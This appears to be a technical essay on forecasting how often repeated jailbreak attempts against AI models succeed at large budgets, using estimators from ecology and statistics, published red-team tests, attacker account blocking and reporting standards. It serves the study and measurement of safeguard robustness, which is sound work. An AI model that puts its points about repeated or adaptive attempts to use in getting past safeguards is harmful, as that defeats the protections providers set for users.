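A forecast for N attempts combines the outcomes of n attempts per prompt with an assumption about the prompts that have rarely or never succeeded. The outcomes alone determine part of the forecast, and the accuracy of the rest depends on the assumption.

### What the attempts settle by themselves

Suppose a tester makes n attempts at each prompt and uses enough prompts that random variation in the results is negligible. The share of prompts with c successes is then the average of C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c) over the prompts, where p is a prompt's chance of success on each attempt. Expanded, this expression has no power of p above p^n, so the results depend only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, which are the first n moments of the distribution of p.

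For N above n, F(N) also depends on moments above the nth. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) point out in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that tossing each of many biased coins n times gives no information about these moments. With one attempt per prompt, for example, a success rate of 10% could mean that p is 0.1 for every prompt, or that a tenth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. The share of prompts solved at least once in ten attempts would be 65% in the first case and still 10% in the second.

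A tester who knows only the success rate at n can still put limits on the success rate at N:

success(n) ≤ success(N) ≤ 1 − (1 − success(n))^(N/n)

The lower limit holds because further attempts can't undo a success. The success rate stays at this limit if none of the remaining prompts can ever succeed. The upper limit follows from Jensen's inequality. Since (1 − p)^N is (1 − p)^n raised to the power N/n, and N/n is above 1, the average of these powers is at least the power of the average. F(N) is therefore at least F(n)^(N/n), and the two are equal if every prompt has the same p.

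In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the success rate is 73.6% at n = 100. At N = 1,000 it could therefore be anywhere from 73.6% to 99.9998%.

The number of successes per prompt narrows this range a little. Of the 159 prompts, about 16 would have exactly one success in 100 attempts. For one in a hundred of these, that success would come on the last attempt. So on average, 0.16 of the roughly 42 prompts that had not yet succeeded would do so on attempt 100, a rate of 0.39% per attempt. The rate can't rise, because the remaining prompts only get harder on average, so at most 97% of them will succeed in the next 900 attempts. This lowers the upper limit to 99.2%.

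Success counts can sometimes determine a forecast exactly. Tian and colleagues imagine tossing each coin twice and getting two heads, two tails and each mixed order a quarter of the time. Nearly every coin must then be fair, because biased coins would give more matching pairs. If heads counts as a success, the success rate at N = 2 is 75%. That rate alone limits the rate at N = 4 to between 75% and 93.75%, and the counts show that it is 93.75%.

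With exact counts, a tester could extrapolate a long way. A standard result on approximating powers by polynomials implies that two distributions with the same first n moments have success rates at N that differ by at most 4e^(−n²/N). For n = 100 and N = 1,000, this bound is 0.02 percentage points. For N = 10,000 it is more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The missing moments become a serious problem only as N approaches n². But with 159 prompts the counts are far too noisy to extrapolate this far, so any forecast much narrower than the limits above gets its precision mainly from the assumed tail.

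### Butterflies and unseen species

Ecologists have a closely related problem. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, describe the problem and the formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956 to solve it. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. The formula adds the number of species caught an odd number of times and subtracts the number caught an even number of times, 118 − 74 + 44 − …, which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

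A single species shows why this works. If Corbet would catch it x times on average in two years, the probability that he misses it in the first two years and catches it in the next two is e^(−x)·(1 − e^(−x)). Expanding the bracket gives e^(−x)·(x − x²/2 + x³/6 − …). Apart from the alternating signs, these terms are the probabilities of catching the species once, twice, three times and so on in the first two years. The observed numbers of species caught once, twice, three times and so on therefore estimate the sums of these unknown probabilities over all species.

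The same formula can be applied to repeated sampling by treating prompts as species and attempts as trapping periods. For the 159 prompts in the example, its average forecast is that about 10 more will succeed for the first time between attempts 100 and 200, which is correct. But the standard error is about 11, because for each of the 117 prompts that have already succeeded, the formula adds one if the number of successes is odd and subtracts one if it is even.

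The formula becomes unreliable when the forecast goes beyond doubling the number of attempts. If there are t times as many new attempts as old ones, a prompt with c successes gets the weight −(−t)^c. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 means t = 9, so the weights are 9, −81, 729 and −6,561 for one to four successes. One extra prompt with four successes would lower the forecast by 6,561 prompts, although only 42 remain. Orlitsky and colleagues explain that the formula fails mainly because of this noise, not because it is wrong on average.

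Shrinking the weights for high counts reduces the noise but adds some bias. The resulting forecasts have guarantees for t up to roughly the logarithm of the number of specimens, and provably no method can do much better for every possible distribution. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) gives the best achievable rate more precisely. Apart from logarithmic factors, reducing the typical error tenfold takes about 10^R times as many specimens, where R is the factor by which the total sample grows. That is a hundred times as many if the total sample doubles, and ten billion times as many if it grows tenfold.

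These limits don't apply directly to prompts. They cover the worst possible distribution, which may contain any number of rare species, whereas a tester knows that exactly 42 prompts remain. They also measure error relative to the number of specimens, not species. The 159 prompts would have about 1,450 successes in 100 attempts each, so an error that is small relative to that total could still exceed 42. The theorems therefore don't rule out a forecast at ten times the measured budget or guarantee one at three times. They do show how quickly counts become less useful for forecasting beyond twice the measured budget if the forecaster assumes nothing about the tail.

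Such an assumption makes the range much longer. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) assumes a power-law tail for the most distant forecasts and multiplies the number of species found so far by (N/n)^α, where α is the share of those species that turned up exactly once. The anchored rule of Feng and colleagues has the same structure, multiplying the share of prompts without a success by (n/N)^b.

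The counts also give a quick estimate of b. Under a power law, the prompts not yet solved after n attempts succeed at a rate of about b/n per attempt, so b is roughly the number of prompts with exactly one success divided by the number with none. In the example, that is 16/42, or 0.38, close to the true 0.4. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.11, compared with 0.048 for a beta fit to all the counts, so it is useful only as a quick check.

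### Recovering the distribution of p

Another approach is to estimate the whole distribution of p without assuming its shape. The psychometrician Frederic Lord studied this problem for test scores in 1969. If each prompt is treated as a coin and each sample as a toss, Tian and colleagues prove that with n tosses per coin no method can guarantee an error below 1/(4n), and that their own method has an error of about π/n when there are enough coins. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) shows that maximum likelihood also achieves an error of order 1/n, provided that n is at most about the logarithm of the number of coins, which is about 5 for 159 prompts.

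However, a small error in this sense doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Both papers measure error by how far probability has to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one, and errors in the hard tail barely affect this measure. In the example, setting p to zero for the 4.8% of prompts with p below 0.0001 changes the distribution by less than 0.000005, but raises the share of prompts without a success after a million attempts from 0.7% to 4.8%.

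### How far the published tests reach

The ratio N/n shows how far each test extrapolated.

| Test | n | N | N/n | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, images | 1,000 | 7,200 | 7.2 | 6.3 points |
| Hughes and colleagues, speech | 1,000 | 7,200 | 7.2 | 2.5 points |
| Hughes and colleagues, text | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 4.4 points |
| Feng and colleagues | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 points |
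| Feng and colleagues | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.3 points |
| Biroli, second collection, lenient judge | 50 | 1,950 | 39 | F(N) off by a factor of 1.3 |
| Biroli, main collection | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | F(N) off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2 |

In the two tests with the largest ratios, n is the number of augmentations, each with 100 or 300 answers. Among the tests in the table that used one answer per attempt, the largest ratio is 20.

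Kazdan and colleagues also forecast results at N = 1,000. They spread 10,000 attempts over 100 to 200 prompts, an average of 50 to 100 per prompt, so their ratio is 10 to 20. They also tried budgets as small as one attempt per prompt, a nominal ratio of 1,000, but their errors grew as the budget shrank. The average budget understates how much data they had on hard prompts, which received most of the attempts.

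None of these tests measured a success rate beyond N = 10,000. A million attempts is 100 times that number, and 10,000 times as many as a tester with n = 100 makes. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the researchers could test, and that their data could not resolve values of p below 0.0001. The success rate at a million attempts depends on prompts with p near one in a million, which almost never succeed in 10,000 attempts.

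The ratio alone is therefore not enough to judge a test. An accurate forecast from 100 to 1,000 attempts is evidence about prompts with p between roughly 0.01 and 0.001. It supports a forecast from 100,000 to a million attempts only if the distribution keeps the same form over the next three powers of ten, which is uncertain.

This matters more when more prompts remain without a success. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the anchored rule forecasts a success rate of 99.3% at a million attempts. If every prompt with p below 0.0001 were impossible, the rate would still be 95.2%. The gap is much larger when success is rare. The September figures for Claude Opus 5 fit both a ceiling of 9.5% and a power law that gives 77% at a million attempts.

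A direct test may be feasible. Of the 159 requests Hughes and colleagues used, about 17 had no success after 10,000 attempts each on GPT-4o. Extending only those to a million attempts each would take at most 17 million more attempts, about ten times as many as making 10,000 attempts at all 159.

### The same prompts or new ones

In most of these tests, the forecast is for the success rate on the same prompts that supplied the data. A forecast for similar prompts in general has an additional standard error from the choice of prompts. For 159 prompts and a success rate of 89%, this error is √(0.89 × 0.11/159), or 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 94% even if the success rate on those 159 prompts is measured perfectly.

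Hughes and colleagues computed their error bars by resampling attempts, not requests, so the bars leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. More attempts at the same requests wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. Bringing the standard error down to one percentage point would take about 980 requests.

Feng and colleagues tested the effect by fitting their rule to some of the 159 requests and forecasting the success rate for all of them. The average error rose from 1.7 points when they used all the requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Random subsets of these sizes differ enough by chance to explain the whole increase. Errors on new requests would be larger, since the full set included the requests used in the fit.

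Biroli's test on a held-out half of the requests is stricter, but those requests still came from the same collection. The problem is less severe when a tester compares models on the same prompts. A set that happens to be easy then raises every model's success rate, and much of the error cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from another.

To include this uncertainty in a forecast, a tester can draw prompts at random from the set with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat the process a few hundred times. Biroli repeated it 200 times. The spread of the results is still a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because people write and select benchmark prompts instead of drawing them at random from real requests.

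### Changes from outside the test

Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted constants describe one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge. The choice of requests made a large difference in Biroli's data. With the same model and judge, 5 of the 400 requests (1.25%) in the main collection had no success after 10,000 attempts, while 86 of the 200 (43%) in the second collection had none after about 2,000. For one curve to fit both results, the share of requests without a success, F(N), would have to fall 34-fold as N rose fivefold, which implies a tail exponent of about 2.2.

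A new model version or filter also changes p. If it only shifts the curve, a small test is enough to correct the old forecast. If a filter blocks some requests completely, the success rate stays below 100% however many samples are drawn, and this limit can't be predicted from the old data.

Providers can also block accounts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider blocks the account with probability d after each failure. An attacker with one account then succeeds on a given request with probability p/(p + d − pd). For p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, that is 9%, although unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. A forecast for a million attempts is relevant only if somebody can make that many, which depends on how many accounts an attacker has and how quickly the provider reacts.

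Real traffic mixes harmful requests with harmless ones. Feng and colleagues consider a stream of N requests in which a share h is harmful. If the harmful ones all repeat a single request, F(N) is approximately C·(hN)^(−b), because only the harmful attempts count. If each harmful request is instead chosen at random from the whole distribution, the chance of no success falls exponentially. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the chance that 100 harmful attempts all fail is 26% if they repeat one randomly chosen request, but less than 0.01% if a new request is chosen for each attempt.

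Forecasts can fail worst against attackers who learn from their failures, because p then changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a group of identical prompts starts at p = 0.001 and each failure raises p by 1% of its current value. The success rate is 15.7% after 100 attempts and 85% after 300. A tester who assumed independent attempts would calculate from the first figure that the rate at 300 can't exceed 40%. Even the upper limit derived at the start assumes independence, so it doesn't apply here. The same problem arises with a coding agent that reads its error messages and tries again.

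### What to report with a forecast

A reader can judge a forecast only if the tester publishes enough to check both the data and the assumed tail.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Budgets | n, N and their ratio, the stopping rule, and the number of answers per augmentation |
| Prompts | How many, where they come from, and the standard error due to their choice |
| System | Model version, settings and filters |
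| Judge | Its false-positive rate on the hardest prompts, which should be well below 1/N |
| Prompts never broken | How many had no success, and how many had exactly one |
| Local exponent | Its value over the last tenfold increase in attempts, with a standard error |
| Tail models | Forecasts from at least two that fit the data about equally well, such as a beta and a log-normal distribution |
| Held-out test | The error of a forecast for prompts left out of the fit |

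The held-out test is most informative when it extrapolates by the same factor as the real forecast. A tester who has n = 1,000 attempts per prompt and wants a forecast for N = 10,000 can fit the first 100 attempts at half the prompts, forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts for the other half, and compare it with the measured rate. A large error is a good reason to distrust the real forecast, but a small error is weaker evidence that it can be trusted, because the test covers only prompts that are ten times easier than those that matter at N = 10,000.
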